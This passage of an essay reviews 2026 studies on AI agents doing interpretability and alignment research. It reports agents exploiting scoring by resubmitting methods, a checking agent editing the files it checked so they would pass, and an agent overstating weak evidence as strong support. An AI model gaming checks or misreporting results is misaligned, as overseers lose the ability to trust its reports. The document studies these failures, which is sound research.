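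This scheme would have avoided one mistake of 2024, because a better reconstruction earns no reward unless it helps with a task. It might still have allowed weak baselines, because the second agent's performance with the new method is compared only with its own performance without it. If the agent can't train a linear probe when it works without the method, the method could earn a high reward and still be worse than a probe.

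Pfau and Irving see two main obstacles. The first is that a language model can't be the judge, because an agent that optimises for a judge's approval will learn the judge's biases instead of explaining the network. This limits work on goals such as finding out when a model would behave badly, since recognising bad behaviour requires a judge. The second is that other alignment questions consist of making a vague idea precise, and nobody can write down a score for that in advance.

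Even a successful programme might not produce understanding. They give a 5% chance that it would explain networks fully and a 35% chance that it would explain a large part of their performance. They give 25% to a collection of separate tools that offers people no general insight, 15% to methods that ignore the model's internals and beat interpretability on every task, and 20% to other outcomes. The 15% outcome already has some support, since Barez and colleagues report that current interpretability tools have not clearly helped agents that investigate models.

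Pfau and Irving expected automation to require agents that can do tasks that take a person between 40 and 1,000 hours. They assumed that the length of task agents can manage doubles every 100 to 250 days, which gave a two-thirds chance of automation between 2027 and 2030. Going from 40 hours to 1,000 takes 4.6 doublings, or between 15 months and just over three years, so uncertainty about how hard the research is accounts for much of the range. They also note that if some of a researcher's hours are spent on work that could be done in parallel, only the longest serial part should count. Agents would then only need to manage shorter tasks, and automation could come sooner.

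### Ten problems with a score

Anthropic's study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI agents as alignment researchers on the kind of work that Pfau and Irving thought suitable. It covered ten kinds of misbehaviour in models, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Although these are faults in models rather than in research methods, fixing them also involves proposing an idea, running an experiment and checking the result.

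For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to retrain a small open model, each limited to about 30 minutes on one GPU, and shared their code and scores. Three to five benchmarks measured each problem, and the score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

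If a model is honest on 60% of questions before training and 80% after, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a poor result on one benchmark lowers it sharply. A method that closes 50%, 50% and 2% of the gaps on three benchmarks scores 17%, although the ordinary average is 34%. A method that fails to improve one benchmark scores zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's performance on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

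The agents made progress on all ten problems. Their top-scoring methods also improved performance on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the result did not generalise. Several different measures therefore seem necessary, and any field that relies on one risks the same failure.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours per idea, and Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Runs that started from a human idea did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own.

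Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct comparison, because the human researchers never saw their results and could not improve their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of two points, the best score would be about five points too high. The study shows that agents can try far more ideas than people can, but it does not show that their ideas are better.

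A monitor found agents trying to exploit the scoring in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and none of these became a reported result. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. The agents also tended to converge on one approach. On flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own less flattering answers, an idea already prominent in the literature.

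### Two questions without a score

Agents did much worse when they had no numerical score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for GPUs. The papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would conference submissions.

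They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including reviewing the literature, repairing faulty GPU set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own.

The trouble started when early tests went badly. The agents used small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours. In the project on tables, the agent gave up on all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It had tested a few signals inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no internal signal would help. One reviewer called this "a huge leap". The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, but they added caveats instead of starting again and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

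An agent like this could make interpretability's problem worse. It finds negative results quickly, but some of its tests are too weak to support them, and a team that trusted it might drop a good method after a day.

Two projects are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and the agents had to submit something even if they had found nothing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Repeating the project on tables, this time with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, led to most of the same problems, though that agent found a dataset with a real change in it. The team plans to test newer models.

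### Agents that check interpretability research

Checking a finished claim is easier than answering an open question, because the checker already knows what to test. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reruns the code behind interpretability research, compares the results with the report and tests whether the findings hold in new settings. They tried it on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. Three of the researchers checked the same projects by hand with the same checklists.

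The agent found 67 of the 87 problems that the humans found and reported 51 more. It took under 30 minutes for most AI-written projects and about an hour for human-written ones, while the humans averaged 2.2 hours. The comparison favours the agent somewhat, because it checked each project three times and a problem counted if any run found it, whereas one person checked each project once. When the agent could only read the code and not run it, its agreement with the humans fell from over 80% to about 45%.

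In one project, an AI agent tried to replicate the name-completion circuit. It reported that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the isolated circuit kept −4.2% of the score gap, meaning that it slightly favoured the wrong name. The checking agent caught this, but in early runs it sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent work out what each component does in six published circuits. The agent questioned the published label of one attention head, which supposedly attends to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues confirmed this doubt with one simple experiment on 150 ordinary texts, in which the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

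The agent's overall performance is harder to judge. Haklay and colleagues scored it by whether its explanations matched the published ones, but those can be wrong, as this head suggests. The language model behind the agent could also list the name-completion circuit's heads and their roles from memory. Scrambling most of the experimental results made the agent's answers much worse, so it was not relying on memory alone. But an agent trained on the literature may still repeat an accepted explanation instead of testing it.

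*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on finding the SAE latent that best represents a concept, such as Portuguese text, among 131,072 candidates. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for separating texts that contain the concept from texts that don't, compared with 98.9 for latents chosen by experts. For steering the model towards the concept, the best score was 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' latents. Tan and colleagues found that agents often misread their own measurements. The test may also explain part of the gap, because the agents could measure which texts activated a latent but could not try steering with it, and AxBench had shown that a latent that detects a concept well may steer badly.

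### Which part of the delay would shrink

The strongest case for large time savings is in testing. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a group of agents that propose, run and verify experiments using a library of 32 interpretability methods. With such a library, a team could compare each new method with every standard baseline, on many datasets and with randomised controls, all in parallel.

The comparison of SAEs with linear probes gives a rough idea of how much time AI systems could save. Of the 16 months between *Towards Monosemanticity* and the paper by Kantamneni and Engels, roughly six went on building good enough SAEs, four went on the test, and six were avoidable. Agents that did the four months of testing in two weeks would save three and a half months. The larger saving would come from starting sooner, because most of the six avoidable months could also disappear if testing took so little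 effort that teams routinely tried every new SAE on a set of tasks.

Build time would probably shrink less. Agents can write the code and try many designs, but they still have to train one generation of SAEs before finding the fault that the next should fix. The limits on dividing work among people also apply to agents.

All this assumes that someone asks for the right test. A thousand agents told to improve SAEs in early 2024 would probably have worked on reconstruction and sparsity, the measures that had misled people, and produced better scores without making SAEs more useful. Copies of one model are also likely to miss the same things, as the convergence in Anthropic's study suggests. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues consider this kind of error a serious risk even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone (*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, 2026). Systematic errors that neither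 people nor agents notice may lead people to believe wrongly that a model is safe, whereas they would know if the research had found no solution. Pfau and Irving co-wrote the paper, so their optimism about scored tasks does not extend to work that is hard to check.

How much agents can help therefore depends on what a score can settle:

| Question | Objective score | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
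| Does an SAE probe beat a linear probe? | AUROC on new data | Whether the baseline and tasks were fair |
| Does a published result replicate? | Difference between old and new numbers | Whether the result supports the claim |
| Do two attention heads do the same job? | Change in output when their weights are swapped | What the job is |
| Does retraining reduce a known fault? | Several benchmarks, including an unseen one | Whether there are faults nobody has measured |
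| Is an explanation of a circuit good enough? | None agreed | Nearly everything |
| Should a team drop a method? | None | Nearly everything |

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes measuring whether explanations help an expert, such as a doctor using a diagnostic model, notice the model's mistakes. This would give a number, but experts would have to read the explanations and work on real cases, which AI agents can't do for them.

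When people doubt that a result is real, AI agents could help convince them sooner. DeepMind's researchers did not trust a single failure, and agents could have run the same comparison on a hundred tasks. Agents would help less when people accept the numbers but disagree about what they mean. More experiments would not have settled the dispute over subspace patching or established what Redwood's causal scrubbing scores meant.
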